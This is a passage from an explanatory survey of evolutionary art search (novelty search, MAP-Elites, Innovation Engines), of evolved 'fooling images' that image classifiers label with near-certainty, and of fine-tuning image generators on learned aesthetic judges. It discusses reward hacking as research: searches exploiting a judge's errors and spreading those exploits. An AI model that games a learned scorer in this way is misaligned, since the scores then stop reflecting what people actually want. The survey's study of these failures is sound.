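Covering a space evenly also doesn't ensure that many of the results are useful. In one of Gomes and colleagues' mazes, which had no outer boundary, 99.5% of the reachable space was irrelevant to the task, so a uniform search would spend 199 of every 200 trials there. Images compared pixel by pixel are an extreme case, because an image drawn uniformly from all possible images is random noise. If the uniform-sampling claim holds for such a search, the search will produce noise in the long run.

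### What the designer still has to specify

Without a quality score, the designer must still choose the behaviour description, the distance measure, the value of k and the rule for the archive. The designer also chooses how genomes turn into behaviours and what limits the environment imposes, and these two choices together determine what the search can reach.

The behaviour description is the hardest of these choices, according to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*. *Agent Spaces* (2021) calls it subjective and argues that the resulting exploration depends on the practitioner's beliefs. Lehman and Stanley write that the novelty measure, like a quality score, "must be fitted to the domain". They described maze robots by their final positions because the task was to reach a particular place.

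The choice of how to describe behaviour can supply much of the information that a goal would have. *Quality Diversity* (2016) calls a description "aligned" with quality if searching for new behaviours tends to lead to better ones. In an enclosed maze, a robot's final position is highly aligned, because a robot that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the exit. Aligned descriptions are harder to find in art, where there is no general reason to expect a picture with a new combination of brightness and contrast to be better. Some later methods learn from data how to measure difference, so the choice depends partly on the training data.

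Novelty search also needs a way to decide when to stop and what to keep. In a maze, a program can check whether a robot has reached the exit without using the result to select parents. An archive of images has no equivalent check, so a person has to look through it or a learned judge has to rank it. If a judge ranks the images, its errors affect the final choice, although they did not steer the search.

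### MAP-Elites and the return of the judge

A simple way to restore quality is to add a quality score to the novelty score. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) calls this "novelty-augmented optimization", to distinguish it from pure novelty search. But the sum still favours regions where quality scores are high. *Quality diversity* methods instead look for the best candidate of each kind, including kinds that score poorly overall. The earliest of these methods, novelty search with local competition, compares a candidate's quality only with that of candidates that behave similarly.

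MAP-Elites does the same with a grid. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the following steps:

1. Choose a measure of performance and a few features, and divide the range of each feature into intervals. The combinations of intervals form the cells of a grid.
2. Generate some random genomes, measure their features and performance, and place each one in the matching cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep the one that performs best.
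3. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of its genome.
4. Measure the copy's features and performance. Place it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or if the copy performs better than the current occupant, which the program then discards.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until time runs out or the grid is full enough.

For example, an artist might divide images into ten levels of brightness and ten levels of symmetry, which makes 100 cells, and have a learned judge score each image from 0 to 10. A dark, symmetrical image with a score of 4 enters its cell if the cell is empty. Another dark, symmetrical image with a score of 5 can replace it, but a bright image with a score of 9 can't, because it belongs in a different cell.

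The grid limits the reward for noise. Images of random noise have almost the same brightness and symmetry, so thousands of them fill only one or two cells. If the judge gives noise a low score, more attractive images with the same brightness and symmetry will replace it.

Inside each cell, however, the program selects on the judge's score alone. In the earlier example with normally distributed quality and error, error accounts for about 2.7 points of the best score among 10,000 images. If those images fall evenly into 100 cells, and the features are unrelated to quality and error, each winner is the best of about 100, and error accounts for about 1.8 points of its score. The average winner is less overrated, but the program now keeps 100 overrated winners instead of one.

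This calculation treats the images as independent, but MAP-Elites breeds new images from earlier winners. Mouret and Clune consider it an advantage that mutating a solution from one cell can produce the best solution for another. The same process can spread an exploit: if the judge overrates a certain texture, a darker or more symmetrical version of it may win further cells. An overrated image keeps its cell until another image scores higher, whereas novelty search stops rewarding copies of an exploit once it is in the archive.

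The grid doesn't require a judge. In their spiral experiments, Salehi and colleagues also used a version with no measure of performance, in which a new solution always entered an empty cell but replaced the solution already in a cell only with a small probability. When a learned judge measures performance, MAP-Elites can produce a collection of that judge's mistakes. *Quality Diversity* notes that researchers have used it to generate sets of images that fool neural networks.

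## Experiments: evolving images to satisfy image-recognition networks

An image-recognition network takes a picture and returns a confidence, from 0 to 100%, for each category in its training data. It classifies pictures by what they show rather than how good they are, which makes its mistakes easy to check, because people rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a starfish. In 2015 Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to maximize this confidence. They hoped for recognizable pictures, but mostly got patterns and static that no person would have labelled as the networks did.

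### How the search worked

Nguyen and colleagues used two networks. LeNet, which classifies handwritten digits, got 0.94% of its test digits wrong. The other, a version of AlexNet, sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs. Its top-ranked category was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs, whereas a random guess would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

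The search algorithm was MAP-Elites, with one cell for each category. The program compared each mutant with the champions of all the categories, so a single mutant could replace several of them at once.

These cells protect less against noise than a grid of brightness and symmetry does, because the network supplied both the categories and the scores. Static could fill any category in which the network gave it a high score.

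The confidences for one image must add up to 100%. The network gives each category a raw score z and converts the raw scores into confidences with the softmax formula:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_n)).

Confidence depends only on the differences between raw scores. If 999 categories have a raw score of 0, the remaining one reaches 99.99% confidence at a raw score of about 16. If every raw score drops by 10, the confidence stays at 99.99%. High confidence therefore means an image fits one category much better than the others, which is possible even if it fits none of them well. If two categories tie for the highest raw score, neither can exceed 50%.

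The program drew its images in two ways. In one, the genome listed every pixel value, which took 784 numbers for a digit and 196,608 for a colour image of the size used for ImageNet. These searches started from random static. In the other, each genome was a CPPN. CPPNs could reasonably be expected to produce recognizable pictures, because Picbreeder's users had already bred some. The ImageNet network's first label for those pictures often related to the name the breeder had chosen, so the search could reach pictures that both people and the network recognized.

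### What the search produced

In fewer than 50 generations, every run that evolved raw pixels produced unrecognizable images that the digit network classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. Images evolved with CPPNs reached the same confidence after a few generations. They had more strokes and other regular features, but still did not look like digits. Those labelled 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and those labelled 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

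Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the digit network had learned from too few examples, so they repeated the experiment with ImageNet. Evolving raw pixels was much less successful there. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 categories was 21.59%, although images in 45 categories reached at least 99%. Images evolved with CPPNs reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. On 50,000 real photographs, the network's median confidence was 60.3%, and 86.7% on those it labelled correctly. Its confidence therefore did not distinguish the evolved patterns from real photographs.

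A person who knew the label of a CPPN image could often see features of the labeled object in it. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. The search needed to produce only the features that distinguish a category from the others, not the whole object. Many images also repeated one element many times. When the researchers removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly, which suggests that the network responded to local details more than to an object's overall structure.

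The network was hardest to fool with images evolved to pass as dogs or cats. ImageNet divides these animals into many breeds, and an image that suits several breeds equally well can't score highly for any of them. The researchers also suggested that the large number of dog and cat photographs had made the network more reliable on these animals, but the experiment could not separate the two explanations.

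The researchers also produced mostly unrecognizable images with 99.99% confidence without evolution, using gradient ascent, which calculates how changing each pixel would affect the confidence and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Adding a simple penalty that kept pixel values from drifting too far made the images more recognizable, but reduced the average confidence to about 98.6%. More recognizable images could therefore score almost as high, but optimizing for the score alone did not favor them. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) later used a generator network to make images that strongly activate particular neurons, to study what those neurons have learned.

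### Attempted defences

Image-recognition networks share many mistakes, so checking images with a second network is only a partial defence. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against one ImageNet network and showed them to another that differed only in its random starting weights. The second network gave the same top label to about 64% of the images, although only about 6% received at least 99% confidence from both. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, gave the same top label to 17% to 21% of the images, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance.

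According to the magazine Nautilus, Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, pointed a phone at the evolved "starfish" image, and an object-recognition app also labeled it a starfish. The app used a different network, and the angle and lighting differed from the original.

When two networks of the same design gave an image the same label, the one that had guided the search was more confident in over 90% of cases. The search had therefore also exploited some errors specific to that network.

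The researchers then evolved images against three networks at once, scoring each image by their average confidence. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 categories had a fooling image with an average confidence of at least 90%. An average that high requires each network to be at least 70% confident, so these images fooled all three. The median across categories was 65.2%, compared with 88.1% for a single network after 5,000 generations. The ensemble probably made fooling harder but didn't prevent it. Two of its three members, AlexNet and CaffeNet, had very similar designs, so a more varied group might have been harder to fool.

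The other defence was to train the network on its own mistakes. The researchers put images that had fooled the digit network in an eleventh category and trained a new network on the enlarged set. They then evolved images against the new network, added those to the eleventh category and trained again, repeating this until they had a fifteenth network. By then, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training data. The search kept finding new fooling images even though each network had learned to reject the old ones. The median confidence the networks gave these new images dipped to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but recovered each time and was 99.15% for the fifteenth.

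Retraining worked much better for ImageNet. A single round cut the median confidence of new CPPN images from 88.1% to 11.7% without making the network less accurate on ordinary photographs. However, this took 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the number of photographs in a typical category. Retraining failed when the researchers did not overrepresent fooling images in this way.

The retrained network had learned to detect CPPN images, not just the misleading ones. When the researchers showed it 70 recognizable images that people had bred on Picbreeder, it put 45 of them in the category for fooling images. This is correct for a network that only has to label photographs, because none of the 70 was a photograph. But a program that used this network to guide a search for CPPN art would penalize most of the good pictures along with the bad ones. The improvement may also depend on the drawing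 method, since the researchers evolved only CPPN images against the retrained network.

### Many goals at once

In a companion paper, also from 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune presented the same combination of evolution and a recognition network, which they called an *Innovation Engine*, as a step towards automated creativity. It was meant to address a weakness of novelty search, which can produce endless static if it compares images pixel by pixel. An Innovation Engine would use a neural network to recognize meaningful differences, so that a church and an obelisk would count as different, but two images of static would count as similar. Vice's *How Automating Evolution Could Give Machines Imaginations* describes the evolutionary algorithm as the "artist" and the network as the "judge".

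The first working version had a more modest goal. It evolved CPPNs towards the 1,000 fixed categories of ImageNet, as the fooling experiments had done. Some of the resulting images, such as a skull and a butterfly, were immediately recognizable, and the paper won a best-paper award at a conference on evolutionary computation. Because the categories were fixed, the network could reward better images within them but not kinds of image outside them. Clune told Vice that a real breakthrough would require networks that learn without labelled examples.

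The companion paper also tested whether a search does better when it has many goals. The researchers ran it with 1, 50, 100, 500 or all 1,000 categories, and the median confidence rose with each increase. They attributed this partly to goal switching, which happens when the offspring of one category's champion becomes the champion of another. In a run with all the categories, each had an average of 48.6 new champions, 8.7 of which (17.9%) came from a different category. A half-finished image can thus survive in one category until a mutation makes it useful in another. Searching for many categories also provides more varied parents, which could explain some of the improvement.

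*Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) supports the idea that goal switching helps. Its algorithm evolved images for 14 measures at once and kept the best images for different combinations of those measures. The algorithm outperformed a simple single-objective search, and its performance depended on offspring moving from one combination to another.

The evidence from sound is less favourable. *Cultivating Open-Earedness with Sound Objects discovered by Open-Ended Evolutionary Systems* (2024) describes an Innovation Engine that evolved synthesized sounds for about 500 categories of a sound-recognition network. Goal switching was far more common than with images and produced 63.2% of new champions. But separate searches for ten of the categories scored about as high as the combined search, though they produced much more complex genomes. The researchers suggest that the choice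 of categories may explain these unexpectedly high scores, and ten is a small sample. Frequent goal switching therefore does not show that a search needs many goals to reach high scores.

In the image and sound comparisons, a better result meant a higher confidence from the network that guided the search. Such a result shows that pursuing many goals can help to raise the judge's confidence, but it is little evidence of whether people would prefer the output. If anything, a more effective search should be better at finding the judge's errors. The fooling experiments evolved images for all 1,000 ImageNet categories at once and still produced unrecognizable images for most of them. Nguyen and colleagues report that evolving towards a single category gave the same result, although they don't give the data. Having many goals did not prevent fooling because the search still kept the image with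 the highest confidence in each category.

### The art competition

The researchers entered a selection of the CPPN fooling images in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming. The jury accepted 35.5% of submissions and gave awards to 21.3%. The researchers' entry was accepted and won an award, and the university's art museum displayed it. Nautilus reports that the rules didn't require entrants to say how they made their work, and that the judges learned of the entry's origin only weeks after accepting it. They were therefore not reacting to the novelty of computer-made art.

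Images from the same experiments thus counted both as failures of recognition and as successful art. If the label is supposed to match what a person would see, the network is wrong to label an abstract pattern a starfish, but a jury can still value the pattern for its colour or composition. Whether the images are examples of reward hacking depends on the purpose of the confidence score. They are if the score was supposed to measure recognizability, as the researchers had hoped, but not if it was only a way to produce varied material for an artist to choose from.

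The award is weak evidence that the network's confidence tracks artistic quality. Even if the jury had chosen at random, a single entry would have had about a one-in-five chance of an award. The researchers also chose which images to submit, so human taste had already filtered the output. Some of the appeal may also have come from the CPPNs, which produce smooth and symmetrical patterns regardless of how the network scores them. The direct search had produced static that the network classified with over 99% confidence, but a jury presumably wouldn't have found it as attractive. A better test would have judges compare high-confidence and low-confidence CPPN images without knowing which were which.

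The network's errors may themselves have artistic value. Some evolved images were hard to identify at first but made sense once a viewer knew the label. According to Nautilus, such an image of strawberries could lead people to see them in a new way. A search that produced only typical photographs of strawberries would be more accurate but would probably offer fewer surprises. This is a reason to use a recognition network to suggest images and have a person choose among them, but it doesn't imply that the highest-scoring image will be the best.

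### From flat images to 3D objects

The next version of the Innovation Engine, in 2016, included a direct test of human recognition. In *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, Lehman, Risi and Clune evolved solid objects using a network trained only on flat photographs. Each genome was a CPPN that set the colour and density of material at each point in a 20 × 20 × 20 grid. A program turned this into a solid shape, drew it from six directions and sent the pictures to a version of GoogLeNet. The object's score for a category was the product of the network's confidences in that category for the six pictures.

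Multiplying the scores from the six views gives a low total to an object that the network recognizes from only one side. Six views at 95% give a total of about 74%. Five views at 100% and one at 10% average 85%, but their product is only 10%. The search therefore often produced roughly round objects, such as a goblet, that look much the same from every direction. Because the same network judged all six views, a misleading texture that covers the whole object can still score highly from every side.

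The network also responded to things other than the object. It may recognize a fish only against blue, for example, because photographs of fish usually show water. Lehman and colleagues therefore let the background colour evolve along with the shape, which significantly raised the scores. This was a sensible workaround, but part of a high score could come from the background. The two longest runs each tested 2.5 million objects, which took about three weeks on a gaming laptop. In the more successful run, 18.2% of categories reached an average confidence above 85%. Progress often stalled for particular dog breeds and for complicated subjects such as a grocery store.

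The researchers then printed five of the objects in coloured sandstone and tested the same network on photographs of them. Its top label was correct only for the starfish. It labelled the mushroom a bolete, which is a kind of mushroom, and the hammerhead shark a hammer. It labelled the jellyfish a conch and ranked "jellyfish" fifth. For the goldfinch, the closest labels were two other colourful birds, ranked fifth and ninth. The prints kept some of the features that the network used, but it was much less confident about the photographs than about the drawings.

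To find out whether people saw any resemblance, Lehman and colleagues recruited 23 volunteers through social media for a survey of 20 questions. In each question, the volunteers ranked three pictures by how closely they resembled a named category. One picture showed an evolved object that the network assigned to the category with more than 95% confidence, and another showed one that it assigned with about 20% confidence. The third was a distractor, which the network confidently assigned to a different category. Because the distractor was also highly optimized, the volunteers could not identify the right answers by general visual polish alone.

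The volunteers ranked both of the other pictures significantly higher than the distractor, and their combined rankings never put the distractor first. Random rankings would have put it first in about a third of the questions. The network's confidence was therefore informative about what people saw, at least for these objects.

The test was easier than recognizing an object unaided, because every question named the object. The researchers also drew the questions only from categories in which the search had succeeded by the network's standards. They reported significant differences between the distractor and the other two pictures, but not between the pictures with 20% and 95% confidence. The survey shows that optimizing for "mushroom" produced something more like a mushroom than the unrelated distractor was. It is much weaker evidence that raising the confidence from moderate to near-certain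 improved the resemblance.

### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

The fooling percentages apply to networks designed between 1998 and 2014, not to the vision models of 2025 and 2026, which are much larger, learn from far more data and often describe images in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of categories.

The noisy images that He and colleagues described in 2025, and Earle and colleagues in 2026, suggest that newer models still have a related weakness, which is a reason to keep checking high-scoring images by eye. Neither group tried to make a model name an object with near-certainty in a picture where people see none, so their results don't show how many categories a search like the one from 2015 could still fool, or how long it would take.

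## Experiments: art programs that learn their own critic

The networks in the fooling experiments were trained to name objects, not judge art. Other researchers trained a network on one person's choices or on famous paintings and used it to select images in place of a person. Some also retrained the network between rounds of evolution to teach it to reject the images that had fooled it.

### Learning from one user's choices

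In 1994, Baluja and colleagues tested five neural network designs as judges. They treated the images a user had selected in interactive sessions as examples of good ones.

Little of what the networks learned carried over to new images. Machado, Romero and Manaris (2007), in *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics*, report that the best configuration had an error of 0.2 on images outside its training data, compared with 0.24 for random scores with the same distribution as the training scores. A search guided by such a weak judge would mostly select images that the judge had scored wrongly.

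Norton, Heath and Ventura, in *Finding Creativity in an Artificial Artist*, point to the networks' input, which was every pixel of each image. That is a lot of input for so few examples. Even a greyscale picture of 50 by 50 pixels has 2,500 brightness values, while a person can judge only about 400 images in a long session.

Machado and colleagues doubted that a more accurate network would have been enough. People rate images inconsistently, and the rated images cover only a small part of what a program can draw. A network that reproduced the ratings perfectly would probably lead the search back to the kinds of images the user had already bred.

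### Separating paintings from the program's own images

Machado and colleagues used two sets of images that nobody had to rate. One contained 3,322 works by famous painters, and the other contained images made by their program. They trained a network to tell the two sets apart, then evolved images that the network classified as paintings. They added these images to the program's set and retrained the network for the next round. They intended the paintings to keep the results close to human taste, and the growing set of the program's own images to force its style to change.

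Correia, Machado and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking the Mould*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They collected 26,238 artworks by painters such as Monet, Kandinsky and Picasso, and generated about as many random images with their program. Like Sims's program, theirs draws pictures from formulas. The network never receives the pixels themselves, because another program first reduces each picture to 120 measurements of properties such as colour, complexity, composition and texture. Each round has four steps:

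1. Train the network to separate the two sets. If it mistakes any artwork for the program's work, delete that artwork and train again.
2. Run 30 separate searches of 50 generations, with 100 images in each generation. An image's score is the network's confidence that it belongs with the artworks.
3. During each search, archive the images that score at least 0.5 and differ enough from the most similar images in the archive.
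4. Add the archived images to the program's own set, and return to step 1.

The network's mistakes become training data for the next round. Suppose the network wrongly accepts a dark star shape as a painting. The search breeds variations on it, and the archive stores many of them. The next network then trains on dozens of these shapes, labeled as the program's work. To score well again, the search must find a different mistake or make something more like a painting. Retraining on fooling images worked the same way.

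As a side effect, step 1 moves the system away from human art that it imitates successfully. If the program learns to imitate a certain kind of painting, the network may no longer be able to tell the imitations from the originals, and the researchers then delete the originals. They reason that the program has already explored that style, and that removing unusual works makes the network's task easier. After round 7 they deleted 248 works, including 14 by M. C. Escher and several by Mondrian. After round 13 they deleted four of Monet's paintings of Waterloo Bridge, and could easily identify the evolved images responsible. The deletions over all 13 rounds came to only about 2.5% of the collection.

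### Results over thirteen rounds

The table gives the results of each round. The last column counts the program's own images that the network still misclassified as artworks when the round began.

| Round | Evolved images classified as artworks | Added to training data | Successful searches (of 30) | Own images misclassified at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38,283 | 30,110 | 30 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,426 | 250 | 22 | 0 |
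| 3 | 816 | 195 | 17 | 3 |
| 4 | 752 | 178 | 24 | 3 |
| 5 | 366 | 57 | 10 | 3 |
| 6 | 1,105 | 433 | 21 | 28 |
| 7 | 620 | 131 | 22 | 3 |
| 8 | 191 | 31 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 422 | 115 | 21 | 0 |
| 10 | 692 | 62 | 20 | 5 |
| 11 | 374 | 126 | 22 | 5 |
| 12 | 267 | 101 | 11 | 4 |
| 13 | 842 | 352 | 17 | 7 |

The first network was easy to fool. It accepted about a quarter of the roughly 150,000 images in round 1, and successful searches needed an average of 3.6 generations to find one it accepted. Correia and colleagues explain that the program's initial set contained only random images. Evolved images looked different from these, and the network had to put them in one category or the other. After one retraining, it accepted only about 1% of the images, and successful searches took an average of 18 generations.

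The recovery in round 6 happened because the network was poorly trained. It still misclassified 28 of the program's own images, so the search could return to old styles. Correia and colleagues describe this as exploiting the network's shortcomings.

The researchers interpret round 13 differently, as when the program really changed its style. They found its images more elaborate and detailed than earlier ones, and some unlike anything they had seen before. However, the network for that round began with seven misclassified images, the second-highest number. Training involves some randomness, and after round 2 the searches' best scores did not differ significantly from round to round. The researchers also report only one sequence of 13 rounds. The rise from 267 images to 842 could therefore be partly due to chance.

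The counts also don't measure quality. They fell sharply after round 1 because retraining removed the easiest ways to fool the network, but the images that still passed may have been better art or may just have fooled it in rarer ways.

### What the winning images looked like

Most of the highest-scoring images from the first round were dark and had little contrast. Several were star-shaped, and many contained noise. Some had so little contrast that a person would see a single colour, although adjusting the colours revealed a structure. Several of the 120 measurements ignore contrast, so the network could respond to patterns that people could not see.

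Correia and colleagues write that the images accepted in round 1 differed substantially from both the program's random images and the paintings, as the theory of errors outside the training data predicts.

Before round 1, the network misclassified only one of its own images, a black-and-white star shape. Stars kept returning in later rounds in different styles, and the researchers suggest that this image may be part of the reason. In round 5, the common feature was noise.

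Some results were more encouraging. In round 3, several searches produced strong, contrasting colours that were unusual for the program but common in the paintings. The researchers also thought many images from round 1 resembled those people had bred by hand with similar programs. One of them saw a selection and asked why it included user-guided images.

The researchers made these visual judgements themselves. They also picked the published examples by hand, aiming for as much variety as possible, and acknowledge that this can introduce bias. They did not test whether other people could tell the evolved images from user-bred ones, leaving that for later work.

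### Why they did not use novelty alone

Correia and colleagues object to pure novelty search because they do not consider novelty sufficient for creativity. They also object on practical grounds because, in earlier tests, the space of possible images was so large that it was hard to find suitable ones by searching for novelty alone.

Their program therefore uses novelty only when enough images score well on the network. If fewer than 5 images in a generation score above 0.5, the program selects on the network's score alone. Once more than 15 do, it selects on both score and novelty. It draws a few images at random, discards any that another in the draw beats on both measures, and picks a parent at random from the rest.

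This arrangement limits novelty search but doesn't exclude noise. The program measures the distance between pictures X and Y as

1 − ΣXᵢYᵢ / √(ΣXᵢ² × ΣYᵢ²),

where Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the brightnesses of matching pixels. Two sheets of independent random noise, with brightnesses spread evenly between 0 and 1, are about 1 − (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.25 apart. An image needs an average distance of only 0.01 from its nearest neighbours to enter the archive. If the network accepts noise, the archive will therefore accept one sheet of it after another. Only the retraining after the round can stop this.

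The network is also more weakly tied to human taste than its training set suggests. Machado and colleagues had already noted that an image can pass either by resembling the paintings or by being unlike anything in either set. In the second case, the network is in effect rewarding novelty. The researchers' description of the round 1 images suggests that many passed this way.

Searching for novelty alone has had some success in a narrower space. Correia and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Kowaliw, Dorin and McCormack with biomorphs, which are simple branching figures that a program draws from a few settings. Their automatic search, guided only by novelty, gave results comparable to those of interactive evolution.

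### Critics with longer memories

Soderlund and Blair also retrained their judge, which they called the critic, but added only one image per round. The program evolved each new image until the critic's estimate of the chance that it was generated rather than real fell below 1%. They then added that image to the training data for the next critic.

One experiment used handwritten digits to test how much a critic needs to retain from earlier rounds. Some critics trained on all past images and others only on the last ten. Some started each round from random weights, while others kept the weights from the round before. Each of the four combinations had ten runs of 500 rounds, producing 20,000 images in total. The final critic from each run then scored the images from the other runs.

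Longer memory made a large difference. When critics were retrained from scratch each round, those trained on the full history gave late images from the ten-image runs an average score of 99.3%, where 100% means certainly generated. Those trained on only the last ten images gave late images from the full-history runs an average of 2%. Keeping the old weights between rounds partly made up for the missing images. A critic with a short memory apparently forgets what earlier generated images looked like, so the program can fool it without making more convincing ones. The small archives in the spiral experiments on novelty search failed for a similar reason.

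The scores came from other critics of the same design, so they could not reveal mistakes that all the critics shared. Soderlund and Blair did find that many images looked like digits, and that those that best fooled the final critics tended to be the most realistic. They suggest their images looked more like digits than the earlier fooling images did because their method favours short programs, which tend to draw simple shapes. But their critics also kept learning from past images, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of short programs.

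The critic's mistakes are easier to interpret when the images are photographs of landmarks instead of digits. *Adversarial evolution and deep learning* (Blair, 2019) used between 8 and 45 photographs of each landmark. The critic added up evidence from separate visual features, so an image with plenty of some features could pass even if it lacked others. Some images showed the landscape around a building but not the building itself. Others had the vertical beams of the Golden Gate Bridge without its overall shape.

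Blair values these mistakes because abstract artists also suggest a subject with only some of its features. But a person still had to find the good images. Each run produced 600 or 1,000 images, from which Blair chose five for publication. The critic was little help in choosing them, since nearly every image had to fool it before the next round could begin.

### Learning one artist's ratings

A network can learn one artist's taste much better than Baluja and colleagues' results suggested. In *Deep Learning of Individual Aesthetics*, McCormack and Lomas (2020) trained a second network to predict which visual category Lomas had given each of his images, such as "brain", "balloon" or "mess". It agreed with him on 87% of the test images, while always guessing the most common category would be right about 30% of the time. Lomas himself matched his original labels on 97% of a sample of 100 images,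 so the network was not far below his own consistency.

The network was also more accurate when it was more confident. It was right on more than 97% of the images in the more confident half, but on only 68% of those in the least confident quarter, so an artist could check the uncertain cases by hand. Confidence might not track accuracy during a search, because the fooling experiments showed that evolution can find images that a network misclassifies with high confidence.

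McCormack and Lomas also tried to predict the category from the 12 settings that control how a form grows, before the computer drew it. Accuracy fell to 68%, still better than the 50% of Lomas's existing method. They added these predictions to Lomas's software as maps, so he could look for promising settings near the boundaries between categories. They did not report an automatic search for the images with the highest predicted ratings.

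### Ranking designs in pairs

In *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, Krol and McCormack (2026) let a judge guide the search, and an artist assessed the results. The artist's program draws abstract line patterns from 17 settings. The main judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that can process images and follow written instructions. It compared two designs at a time, using a prompt the artist wrote. The researchers combined the results of these comparisons using Glicko, a rating system for competitive games that estimates each player's strength from wins and losses.

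They also tested CLIP-IQA, which scores each image separately by how much closer it is to one phrase, such as "good design", than to its opposite, such as "bad design".

The artist ranked 100 designs by making 1,500 pairwise choices. The researchers measured agreement with this ranking by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The pairwise judge reached 0.80 and CLIP-IQA 0.79, while the best of four complexity formulas reached 0.43. The pairwise judge reached only 0.64 when the prompt left out the instruction to describe the images and give a reason before choosing.

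Agreement was much worse at the top of the ranking. Neither judge's five favourites included any of the artist's five. Judging by the overlap scores, each judge shared only one of its top ten with the artist, the average for random picks from 100 designs. Each shared nine of its top 20, compared with four by chance. The 100 designs included both curated examples and random ones, many of them messy, so much of the overall correlation may come from separating the messy designs from the good ones. That ability helps at the start of a search, but in later generations the judge has to choose among mostly plausible designs.

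The artist used the pairwise judge to evolve new designs, several of which could be artistically useful. But after several generations, the designs often became too dark and dense, even when the prompt included an instruction to avoid this. Krol and McCormack note that comparing each design with many others reduces the effect of a single bad verdict. This averages out random errors, but not a bias toward density that affects every comparison.

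The artist nevertheless preferred the pairwise judge because its prompts seemed to influence the results more. Prompting it for butterfly-like designs worked to some extent, whereas prompting CLIP-IQA for "insect-like form" made little visible difference. But comparing all 4,950 pairs of the 100 designs took about 16 minutes on a fast graphics card, while CLIP-IQA took less than a second. Using only half the pairs gave almost the same ranking.

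Other projects use pairwise choices for qualities that are hard to score. Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki evolved virtual soft robots by asking a model to compare, for example, how "adorably" or "weirdly" they moved (*An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, 2026). In the art project *Evolution & Foundation* (2026), a model makes local choices, usually between pairs, and its written reasons become part of the artwork. Viewers can examine these reasons, but a plausible reason doesn't show that people would make the same choice.

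### Tests against people after optimization

Few of these projects tested whether people agreed with the judge about images optimized to score well with it. McCormack and Lomas measured their network's agreement with the artist, but on images that had not been optimized against it. Krol and McCormack's benchmark has the same limitation. Their artist did assess the evolved designs, which revealed the drift towards darkness, but this was one person's impression and not a blind comparison. Correia and colleagues, Soderlund and Blair, and Blair assessed their own results.

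Norton and colleagues built DARCI, a program that applies filters to an existing picture to make it match an adjective such as "happy". Its judge consists of 211 small networks, each trained on visitors' labels for one meaning of an adjective. The judge's output makes up half of the score. The other half falls if the result is too similar to the original picture or too different, which discourages results that are far from ordinary images. The researchers asked untrained observers about the quality and novelty of the results and concluded that DARCI is arguably creative. However, each result began as an existing picture, so some of its appeal may have come from the original.

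*Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space* (2024) used a more direct test, in which participants chose the image they liked better from each pair. In one set of ten comparisons, one image came from an automatic search for aesthetic quality and the other was random. This design can show whether the search improved on its starting point. Detecting overoptimization would also require participants to compare images from different stages of the search, because a late image can be better than a random one but worse than one from halfway through.

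## Experiments: training image generators on aesthetic and preference scores

The art programs described so far kept one method of drawing and searched for good genomes. Researchers who work with text-to-image generators usually change the generator itself so that its images tend to score higher. Their judges learn from the choices of many people instead of one artist's ratings. Training on these scores can produce images that people dislike, or images that people like individually but that all look alike.

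### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most current image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both start from random noise and remove it in small steps. To train a flow-matching model, researchers take a real picture x₀, a sheet of noise x₁ and a number t between 0 and 1, and mix them:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁.

The model receives the mixture, the value of t and a caption, and learns to predict v = x₁ − x₀, the direction from the picture to the noise. To draw a new image, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves a short way in the opposite direction.

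Suppose one number in the picture is 0.8, the matching noise is −0.4 and t is 0.5. The mixture is then 0.2 and the correct prediction is −1.2. A step from t = 0.5 to t = 0.4 subtracts 0.1 × (−1.2) and gives 0.32, which is the mixture at t = 0.4. In practice, many pictures could have produced the same mixture, so the model can't predict the direction exactly and needs many steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model that several of the studies below use, uses 40 steps by default.

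This training teaches the model to imitate its pictures, whether or not people like them. Fine-tuning on a judge's score comes afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the generator draws a group of images for one prompt, the judge scores them, and the training program makes the steps behind the better images more likely. A popular algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) measures how much better image i is by its advantage:

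A_i = (R_i − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

Four images with scores of 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.35 have advantages of about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. The algorithm needs only scores from the judge, so the judge can be any program, including one that counts objects. The algorithm also needs some randomness during generation, but a flow-matching model normally turns the same starting noise into the same image. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solved this by adding a little fresh noise at each step.

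The other method passes gradients through the judge. If the judge is a suitable neural network, a program can calculate how a small change to each of the generator's weights would affect the score, and adjust all the weights to raise the score. The fooling experiments used the same kind of calculation to adjust pixels. A method called ReFL saves memory by tracking gradients only through the last step, or last few steps, of generating the image.

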